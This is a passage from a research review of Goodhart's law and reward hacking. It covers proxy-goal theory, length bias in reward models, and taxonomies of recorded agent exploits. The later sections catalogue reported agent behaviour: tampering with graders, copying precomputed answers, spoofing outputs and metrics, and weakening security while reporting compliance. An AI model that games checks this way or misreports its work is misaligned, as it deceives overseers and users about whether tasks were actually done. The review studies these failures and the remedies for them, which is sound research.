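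In the experiments, where the angle was known, the rule prevented every drop. On average it gave up from 10% of the true reward in random environments to 44% in cliff grids. A line fitted to the cases with a drop suggests that stopping early was worthwhile only when the drop would have exceeded about a fifth of the full range of V. Few drops were that large. If the developer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

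*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the goal. With less information, a suitable proxy can still improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

### Is the failure extremal?

Karwowski and colleagues did not sort their results into the four categories, and it isn't obvious which category fits. The triangle has no second agent, so the failure is not adversarial. It is not causal either, because it also happens under pure selection. If an optimizer draws policies at random and keeps the one with the highest U, expected V rises from 0.40 with one draw to 0.44 with two, then falls to 0.30 with five.

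There is a good case for calling it extremal. The edge of the triangle determines which point the optimizer reaches, just as the limit of what is possible does in Garrabrant's truncated normal example. The remedies that *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests for extremal failures also work. Picking at random between the two policies with the highest U, which is a form of quantilization, raises the expected V from 0.2 to 0.6.

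However, Garrabrant defined extremal failures by contrasting them with the ordinary cases in which somebody observed the correlation. In the triangle, nobody inferred the proxy from data. The same rewards apply everywhere, and C was as likely as A or B at the start, so the agent never reaches an unfamiliar situation.

A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post announcing the paper, made a similar objection. If a proxy is within ε of the goal everywhere, optimizing it comes within 2ε of the best possible result, so a serious failure requires a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. The commenter thought Goodhart's law concerns proxies that fail outside familiar conditions, as when Soviet factories rewarded for quantity made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. A co-author replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, whereas many real proxies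 only seem close to the goal on the behavior people have seen so far.

The 19.3% is a share of individual runs, so it doesn't rule out a purely regressional explanation. Dividing the blended proxy U by 1 − t doesn't change how it ranks policies, and it turns U into V plus a multiple of W. Since Karwowski and colleagues drew W independently of V, the proxy is equivalent to the goal plus independent error. With such error, V can rise on average while falling in many individual cases. For example, a scout who looks at ten players instead of five does better on average but sometimes ends up with a worse player. A better test would average V over many random rewards at each level of pressure.

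The formula for the blend doesn't determine the category either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same formula for language models, but there W is a spurious feature that human raters happened to reward, which is closer to a causal failure.

The angle between the rewards was a better predictor than any of these labels, though still a weak one. Its correlation with the size of the drop was 0.29, so it explained about 8% of the variation, while the discount rate, the number of actions and the share of zero rewards each explained less than 1%. Proxies closer to the goal also tended to fail later, with a correlation of −0.34 between the angle and the pressure at which V peaked.

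### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how hard it is optimized. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favors cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

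The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act randomly. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, so its U and V are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, so its U is 0.9 and its V is 1.9. The first robot scores higher on the proxy U but lower on the true reward V.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. If all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two is constant. The same holds if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed. For a finite set of policies, however, they concluded that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

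These theorems apply to regressional, extremal and causal errors, so they cannot be used to distinguish these categories. They also show only that a failure is possible. Nearly all the blended proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments were hackable in this sense, but V dropped in fewer than a fifth of the experiments.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of what their actions do. This case resembles the causal category. When the set of policies is large, such a model is almost certain to reverse the correct order of at least one pair of policies. For any pair reversed this way, a wrong reward combined with the correct model could produce the same reversal. An observer who sees only which policies an agent prefers may therefore be unable to tell a causal mistake from a badly specified goal.

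### Sudden changes in behavior

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used larger simulations: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They wrote nine flawed proxies by hand and trained networks of different sizes on each. For five proxies, larger networks achieved a lower true reward, and for four of these the drop was sudden.

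In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge the car, while those with larger networks stop it on the ramp so that the more numerous highway cars don't have to slow down. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

This looks like the change in regime that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, but the relation between speed and commuting time in the simulator doesn't have to change. In the triangle, a network too small to learn C would settle on B, with a V of 1. A slightly larger network that could learn C would switch to it, lowering V to 0.2 while raising U by only 0.2. The failure on the ramp also fits the causal category, because the agent raises speed in a way that doesn't shorten commutes.

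Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies by how they differed from the goal. Misweighted proxies include the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Ontological proxies use a different quantity for the same idea, such as speed instead of commuting time. Proxies with an error of scope measure only part of the area or period that matters. Performance fell with one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with an error of scope.

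Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the counts depend on how optimization pressure is applied. For example, a misweighted Atari proxy was harmless as networks grew but reduced the true reward when training went on longer. Still, developers could apply this classification before training by comparing the proxy with the goal, whereas the Goodhart categories depend partly on what the optimizer does later.

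Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. If the failures are extremal, bad policies should look unusual. No detector was reliable in every setting. One used the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. It gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic setting but only 45% of the time in the COVID setting, below the 50% expected from guessing.

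### Proxies that work for ordinary behavior

The actions may have been the wrong thing to compare. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that small changes in action can add up to very different situations. For example, an insulin controller that gives slightly smaller doses can leave a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They define a proxy by its correlation r with the goal V in the states and actions that some base policy produces, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes V lower than under the base policy. This definition is close to the extremal category, since the proxy correlates with the goal in ordinary behavior and may be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

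Their remedy is a penalty on the χ² divergence between the two policies' visit counts, which grows quickly when the agent often enters situations that the base policy rarely reaches. They proved that

gain in V ≥ [gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r,

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The agent must also avoid anything the base policy never does. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and U gains 0.9, V must gain at least 0.375. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

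Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy in versions of three of Pan's environments, in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model. The table shows the median true reward in the first four settings (higher is better). The results with a penalty are for the best of several penalty strengths. A developer who couldn't measure V would have to guess which strength was best.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
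|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The χ² penalty raised the gold reward from 16.37 to 16.94, slightly more than the usual KL penalty did, while training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16.

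In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train the agent against the worst goal that has the given correlation with the proxy. Their tighter bound guarantees a gain of about 0.46 instead of 0.375 in the example above. In five environments, their policies also had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

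These results support an extremal reading, because the true reward V collapsed when agents left familiar situations and improved when a penalty kept them close to those situations. But the penalty can fix other kinds of failure too. In the tomato grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call this metric manipulation, which is a causal failure. The same penalty fixed it.

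## Experiments that separate selecting a feature from causing it

A penalty on unfamiliar behavior can fix both extremal and causal failures, so changing the suspected feature directly gives better evidence about which kind occurred. Researchers have done this most often with answer length, because reward models tend to score long answers highly and training tends to make answers longer. Most of these researchers wanted to diagnose or repair reward models, not to test Garrabrant's categories.

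### Two explanations for long answers

Gao and colleagues used length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. In their extremal example, longer answers are always better within the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Past some point, quality stops improving but the score keeps rising. In their causal example, another factor, such as informativeness, makes answers both longer and better. Length itself doesn't improve quality, so a policy that makes answers longer without adding information raises the reward without making the answers better.

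| Change | V if the failure is extremal | V if the failure is causal |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a longer answer of ordinary length | Rises | Rises |
| Lengthen an answer within the ordinary range | Rises | Stays the same |
| Pick an answer of extreme length | Stops rising or falls | Keeps rising |
| Lengthen an answer beyond the ordinary range | Stops rising or falls | Stays the same |

Lengthening answers within the ordinary range is the most practical test, because extreme lengths are rare.

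Gao and colleagues attribute their causal failure to selection, which conflicts with Manheim and Garrabrant's rule that selection alone never causes this kind of failure. If informativeness makes answers longer, the longest of several existing answers will tend to be more informative, and picking it should raise V, the true objective. The failure occurs only if the optimizer adds words without adding information.

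"Lengthening" is also ambiguous. Repeating a point makes an answer longer without improving it, while adding relevant facts may improve it up to a certain length. The same flaw could therefore look causal if researchers pad the answers and extremal if they ask for more detail.

### How much length itself raises the score

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within bands made up 2%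 of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The preference labels were much less strongly tied to length than the reward was. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on those three datasets, respectively.

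These figures are still correlations, and long answers may differ from short ones in other ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length on the score by asking GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter without changing anything else. GPT-4o also corrected typos and tidied the formatting, so they rewrote each answer twice. For example, they would lengthen a short answer, shorten the result, and compare the two rewrites. Since both rewrites are equally tidy, the difference in score should come from length.

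An answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134 originally, 0.174 when rewritten to be longer, and 0.163 when that rewrite was shortened again. The apparent gain from length is 0.040 when the original is compared with the longer rewrite, but only 0.010 when the two rewrites are compared. Across the eight randomly chosen answers with published scores, the average apparent gain drops from 0.019 to 0.002.

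Their estimates for several leading reward models were much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. They concluded that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of such comparisons. If so, neither of Gao's examples describes these reward models well, since both assume that length itself raises the score. However, the method assumes that unintended changes are the same in both directions, which is a weak assumption for length because a model that lengthens an answer is likely to add content and one that shortens it is likely to remove some. Reber and colleagues also measured only the proxy, so they could not tell whether the longer answers were better.

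### Whether the longer answers are better

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double-rewriting method to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and language models acting as judges then compared the versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The models preferred the wordier version 60% of the time. Length and vagueness produced the largest disagreements between the language models acting as judges and people. Across all five features, the feature's strength had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with human preferences.

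This favors the causal explanation, because the exaggerated answers were not unusually long. In one example, about the benefits of exercise, the short answer had 10 words and the long one had 41. If length were useful within the ordinary range, people should have preferred the longer versions. But the long answer also contained more jargon and some new details, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day, so the experiment did not change length alone. The two correlations also average over all five features and might look different for length alone.

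Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall performance on a standard benchmark did not drop. Correcting a misleading preference on ordinary answers therefore helped somewhat, without restricting how far a policy could move.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) measured accuracy, a more objective goal than preference. Seven models answered the same problems normally and then briefly. The brief prompt reduced the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy from 40% to about 67%. Under the extremal explanation, shortening answers of such ordinary length should have lowered accuracy.

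However, Hakim had picked these 115 problems out of 1,485 because large models did worse on them than small ones. Almost any change of prompt would probably have brought the large models closer to their usual accuracy. Regression to the mean would also slightly lower the small models' accuracy, which did fall by 3 percentage points. So the benefit of brevity is probably smaller than it looks.

Shortening answers sometimes hurt performance. Accuracy fell when Hakim allowed only the final answer, and on reading comprehension, brevity slightly widened the large models' deficit. The best length seems to depend on the task and to lie in the middle. This resembles the extremal pattern, except that the decline starts at ordinary lengths.

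Asking a model for more detail can also raise its score by improving the answer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on medical questions with instructions to be concise, to be detailed, or neither. From the concise to the detailed instruction, DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500, and both models scored higher against a checklist. The researchers note that the instruction changed content as well as length, so the result doesn't show that the added length raised the scores. A doctor might well prefer the answer that covers more of the checklist.

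### Reward models that ignore length

If length is only a sign of quality, a reward model that ignores it should be worse at choosing among existing answers but safer to train against. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden factor that drives both quality and length. The reward model is given the length and a noisy measurement of quality, and it learns to reward length because length helps compensate for the noise.

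A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose V has a variance of 1, and the noisy measurement and the length each equal V plus independent normal noise with a variance of 1. The best estimate of V is then a third of the measurement plus a third of the length. Padding an answer by 3 units raises this estimate by 1 and leaves V unchanged. Dropping length from the formula removes the incentive to pad, but the correlation between the estimate and V falls from 0.82 to 0.71. Best-of-n sampling from unpadded answers would therefore select answers with a lower V on average.

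Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs from the Stack dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The reward model's accuracy on existing pairs fell from 70% to 62%, but a policy trained against it beat the ordinary policy in 57% of comparisons, with answers that averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. This fits the causal explanation, although discarding data would also reduce accuracy. Balancing the data did not work on RLCD, where the new policy won only 44% of comparisons. The reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length on that dataset, so balancing had barely removed the bias.

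In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues assumed that features such as length and formatting do not determine quality. They had a language model improve or degrade answers on one attribute at a time, such as factual accuracy, and trained their reward model, Crome, to score the better version higher. They also paired two answers with an unrelated question and labelled them as tied. Neither answer is useful for that question, so any preference between them would have to come from irrelevant features.

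With one 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. Adding the tied pairs gave better results than training on the quality changes alone, so ignoring irrelevant features did not hurt the choice among existing answers in this test. This does not refute the trade-off in the simplified calculation, because the benchmark's answers came from different sources than the training data, and length may have been a worse guide to quality in the benchmark.

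Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome for best-of-n sampling. Against the ordinary reward model, it won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% when n was 4, and won 45% and lost 22% when n was 32. GPT-4 judged the rest to be ties. The ratio of wins to losses stayed close to two to one throughout. If Crome had mainly prevented extremal failures, this ratio should have grown as selection became stricter, though an n of 32 may be too small to show this.

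Srivastava and colleagues assume only that length adds no information about quality once you know an answer's content. Length could still affect quality indirectly, since making an answer longer can change its clarity or completeness. They acknowledge this possibility and preferred unrelated questions to paraphrases because of it.

Other repairs make similar assumptions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as a feature with no causal influence on the true reward. *CoLD* (2025), a method for scoring the steps of mathematical solutions, estimates the effect of length with correctness held fixed and subtracts it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, whereas earlier methods typically assumed a straight line or no particular shape. These methods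 can produce better reward models, but they cannot show that length never helps, because they assume it.

### A policy that filled its length limit

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded length directly. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that counted citations, legal terms and words. The proxy did not measure whether the answer was right. Length had the smallest weight of the three features but changed the most, rising from an average of 107 words to 193. By the end of training, most responses reached the 256-token limit. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

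Nearly all of this drop came from missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk had asked the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90% to 11%. The remaining answers, about 35 in total, were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. Because that sample is small, and just one answer in five was right in a smaller test, it is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

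The failure could be extremal. Extra words do no harm until they leave no room for the answer, and the proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which was more than the limit allowed. The failure could also be causal, since neither citations nor extra words make a yes-or-no answer correct. Neither label fits well, because Garrabrant's categories concern proxies that initially track the goal. In this study, a related score that depended mostly on length had a slight negative relation to correctness even before training.

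Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had simply reached the response length limit. Accuracy in the smaller test fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. That seems early for a failure caused by the limit, but some responses may have been reaching it by then. They suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit. If the answers reappeared, the limit would be the cause and the extremal label would fit better.

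### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

If selection alone never produces causal failures, best-of-n sampling should avoid them, but reinforcement learning may not, because it changes what the model writes. Where causal failures matter, reinforcement learning should therefore produce a lower gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy score.

Gao and colleagues made this comparison, though not to test the causal category. The relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Reinforcement learning had the lower gold reward at first, as the causal category would predict, but later reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues warned against comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement.

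The similarity is weak evidence that causal failures were absent. The gold reward came from another reward model, which may have rewarded length too, so that padding would count as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues also did not measure how length affected either score, so causal failures could have lowered the gold reward under reinforcement learning while another difference between the methods raised it.

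Reinforcement learning also mixes intervention with selection. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(U/λ). This is a gradual form of selection among answers that the original model could already have written. Best-of-n can also pick a padded answer if the model happens to write one.

Singhal and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in which they optimized only length. They either picked the longest of eight answers or trained the model with a reward that peaked at a target length. The table shows how often simulated human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's, along with the average length in tokens.

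| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Training on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Training on the ordinary reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |

On WebGPT and RLCD, training with length as the only reward did about as well as training with the ordinary reward model, while the longest of eight answers was no better than a typical one. This is the opposite of what should happen if length were only a sign of quality, in which case picking naturally long answers would help and training for length would not. The judges may have been biased towards long answers, but that would have favored picking the longest, which produced longer answers than training did.

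Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the result. Repetitive filler would move the policy far from the original model, so the penalty may have pushed it to write more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but lost their clear advantage over the original model's, which supports this explanation. Training for length therefore seems to have improved the content too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

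In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton targeted the causal error with a small experiment, testing whether standard algorithms would try to influence something that merely correlates with their goal. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, made this mistake, but an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the results of its current policy's actions, did not. This fits the distinction between observing a correlation and acting on it. But on-policy learning can reveal the mistake only if the reward depends on the goal. For example, if a reward model overvalues length, a language model trained against it gets a higher reward each time it pads an answer.

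Majka and colleagues found mathematically that learning from data while ignoring its causal structure leads to a mismatch between proxy and goal. Their formalism covers a hidden common cause, a new structure they call "mirror confounding" and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. In Gao's example, informativeness is a common cause because it makes answers both longer and better.

The result supports paying attention to causes, but Manheim noted in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that mistaken beliefs about causes do not always lead to causal failures. A reward model that scores answers as if length caused quality could contribute to regressional, extremal or causal failures, depending on whether the optimizer picks long answers or makes answers longer.

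## Attempts to sort recorded failures of AI agents

In the experiments on answer length, researchers changed one feature they already suspected, but AI agents that run commands and edit files often find flaws that nobody had suspected. Researchers have been collecting these for years. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave that name to behavior that satisfies the literal wording of an objective but misses its purpose. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* proposed sorting Krakovna's list of examples into Garrabrant's four categories.

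Newer collections are much larger and record every command the agent ran. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,860 tasks, such as configuring a server or training a model, from five public benchmarks that check each task with automated tests. The researchers added an instruction to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials they had 395 suspect tasks, and a second round confirmed that 331 of them were hackable.

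In the second round, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) made 6,289 attempts. Of these, 3,632 were hacks, 1,216 were honest solutions and 1,441 failed. An AI judge did most of the classifying, with manual spot checks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) later removed duplicates, which left 323 environments. They checked the first 49 by hand and found no false positives.

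Because the researchers told the agents to cheat, the dataset shows what can go wrong with these verifiers but not how often it would in normal use.

### Eleven exploit types and four categories

Bercovich and colleagues labeled each hack with one or more of 11 types. Two months later, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to recognize hacks in this dataset. In their discussion, they wrote that the 11 types map onto the four Goodhart categories, but they assigned only four of them to categories.

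| Exploit type | Hacks | What the agent does | Category given by Belenky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests without doing the work | Extremal |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Makes up the expected output | Extremal |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Follows the wording of the task but not its purpose | Causal |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the tests or the answers | Adversarial |
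| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces system software | None |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass | None |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changes shared data by a side route | None |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds unused code to satisfy an automatic check | None |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Falsifies timers or scores | None |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakens security while reporting compliance | None |
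| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presents the exploit as legitimate | None |

The four failure types assigned to Goodhart categories account for 73% of all labels. Some of the others look easy to place. For example, metric spoofing closely matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal failure.

The average hack has about 1.8 labels, so the mapping can put one run in several categories. For example, if an agent reads the answers and then prints them, the run gets the labels "structural extraction" and "output spoofing", which make it both adversarial and extremal.

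It is also unclear what "extremal" means here. The dataset records only whether a run earned the reward, so the proxy has no extreme values, and an empty program that passes has the same U as a genuine solution. The label makes more sense if it refers to unusual programs instead of unusual scores. Test results may track quality well among programs written to solve the task and poorly among programs written only to pass. But under that reading, one can't check the label by plotting V against U, as one can with reward models.

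Belenky and colleagues define the categories somewhat differently from Manheim and Garrabrant, and give their own examples. Their extremal example is an agent that raises test coverage with tests that pass trivially. Their causal example is an agent that writes passing tests without the careful work that normally makes tests a sign of good code. The two examples are hard to tell apart because the same worthless tests could fit either one.

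They put none of the 11 types under regressional, probably because of how the dataset was built. When an agent makes an honest mistake and passes because the tests happen to miss it, the error is regressional, but a judge looking for exploits would probably count the run as a legitimate solution. Algorithmic simplification is the closest of the 11 types to regressional. A regressional effect is also a property of averages, so a single run can't show it.

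Belenky and colleagues originally hoped that types of hack would emerge from the data. They grouped similar runs automatically, had a language model name each group, and retrained the network with those names as extra labels. After three rounds they had four groups, which barely distinguished hacks from other runs (the adjusted mutual information was 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). They concluded that the names reflected the naming prompt more than the data. The network was small and trained on a laptop, so natural groups may still exist, but this attempt doesn't support any particular taxonomy.

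### Sorting by what the agent does or attacks

Other researchers have sorted failures in different ways. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, and did not tell them to cheat. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program reads the log of each run and assigns up to six types by fixed rules:

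- **Leakage:** the agent takes the answer from information that lies near the task but isn't part of it.
- **Tampering:** it changes code or data that the evaluation relies on.
- **Sequence manipulation:** it skips required steps and fakes their results.
- **Proxy gaming:** it exploits weaknesses in how the grader reads the output, or in a stand-in measure.
- **Special-casing:** it tailors its work to the checks it can see.
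- **Denial of evaluation:** it disrupts the grading, which earns no credit in this benchmark.

If a run fits several types, a fixed order of precedence decides which one is primary, with tampering first and special-casing last. Sequence manipulation was the most common, at 31%, followed by leakage at 24%. (A chart caption puts tampering second, at 19%, but says that the top two make up over half, which is true only with leakage.)

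In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort failures by the part of the system that the model exploits. At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits such as length. At the representation level, it reaches an accepted answer by a shortcut and makes up the reasoning. At the evaluator level, it exploits the judge's blind spots, and at the environment level, it alters the tests, tools or logs. They expect exploitation to move up through these levels as models become more capable.

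*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarizes the four Goodhart categories as related work but groups its case studies under four different principles: metrics are only proxies, people game them, they favor the short term, and many of them come from addictive online environments.

One of their cases suggests why single labels would have been awkward, since one target produced several kinds of failure. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, some kept patients waiting in ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Cancelling operations sacrifices something the target left out, while relabelling a stretcher manipulates the metric directly. There may also have been false reporting, because 90% of patients were seen within four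 hours according to official figures, but only 69% according to a survey of patients.

These other schemes are easier to apply to agents because a program can detect leakage or tampering from a log of the files an agent opened and changed. Classifying the same run as extremal or causal requires knowing how U and V are related in ordinary cases and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the log doesn't contain that information.

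### Whether the other schemes point to remedies

Classifying failures by which part of the system failed helps people work out roughly where to make the repair. For example, one of Thaman's tasks required an agent to extract certain records from a large log. OpenAI's o3 found a file with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. After Thaman removed that file from the agent's environment, o3 solved the task honestly.

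Thaman tested four remedies separately and together. The baseline exploit rate was 6.5%. (The 13 published rates average only 4.6%, so the baseline seems to come from a different mix of runs.)

| Remedy | Exploit rate | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Restricting access to files | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Randomizing intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Protecting the grader and reading outputs strictly | 3.8% | 2.7 |
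| Verifying each step | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 |

The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the original total of 6.5. Some exploits must therefore have been preventable by more than one remedy, so types and remedies don't match one to one. Thaman reports these results for all exploits together, but testing whether the six types predict remedies would require the same table for each type. Such tables might show, for instance, that restricting file access stops leakage but not sequence manipulation.

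Zhong and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the location of a flaw matters. They had one AI agent attack a verifier, a second repair it, and a third confirm that honest solutions still passed. The agents shared repairs that might help with other tasks. On KernelBench, where every task uses the same checking code, the success rate of a stronger attacker fell from 76% to 0%. The final verifier for the task they examined consisted entirely of repairs first made for other tasks. On Terminal Bench, where tasks share only some standard test code, the attacker's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if repairs carry over between tasks that share a faulty component. An engineer who knew only that a flaw was extremal or causal could not tell which other tasks have the same component.

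Fixing one flaw often isn't enough. In a task that asked for a virtual display, agents found three independent ways to fake the display, and blocking any one of them left the other two available.

The survey's four levels are less helpful for choosing remedies. Wang and colleagues group remedies separately, by whether they make the reward richer, limit how hard training pushes against it, or update the evaluator along with the model. They do link the levels to these ideas in a table, where they treat exploitation of the environment as the limit of optimization pressure, which would suggest reducing the pressure. In Thaman's experiment, however, the best single remedy protected the grader without changing the pressure on the agent.

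Thomas and Uminsky recommend the same three remedies for all of their cases: using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected. Their principles explain why metrics fail but don't help much in choosing among remedies.

Belenky and colleagues say that each Goodhart category implies a different mitigation, but they don't name the mitigations, so their mapping can't be tested against these results. On present evidence, sorting failures by what the agent attacked is probably more useful to someone repairing a verifier, though nobody has directly compared the two ways of sorting.

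### Whether the adversarial cases have arrived

Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for adversarial failures, but warned that their curves might stop holding once models could manipulate the proxy on purpose. Agents can now do this. In Thaman's benchmark, tampering was one of the two leading exploit types for o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although nobody had told them to cheat. None of these collections measures V at increasing levels of optimization, so they don't test whether the curves still hold.

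Capability doesn't explain which models use exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, more than any other model, with no recorded exploits. o3 completed 87.9% and used exploits in 11.8% of runs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were built on the same base model, but V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on examples. Thaman considers this strong evidence of a link between reinforcement learning and reward hacking, but notes that the two training processes also differ in other ways.

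An agent counts as adversarial only if it has a competing goal as well as the ability to manipulate. Terminal Wrench supplied such a goal in the prompt, so arguably all 3,632 hacks were adversarial, not only the 529 that involved reading the tests or answers. But the models did not adopt the goal equally. Despite the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%.

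In Thaman's benchmark, nobody gave the agents a competing goal. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the exploit would save time. In one case the agent reasoned that checking a folder of metadata would be quicker than searching hundreds of megabytes of logs. This suggests that it was trying to finish the task with little effort, and perhaps had not identified the folder as off limits. Counting the pursuit of a high U as a competing goal would make every policy trained on a proxy an adversary, including those that Gao and colleagues trained.

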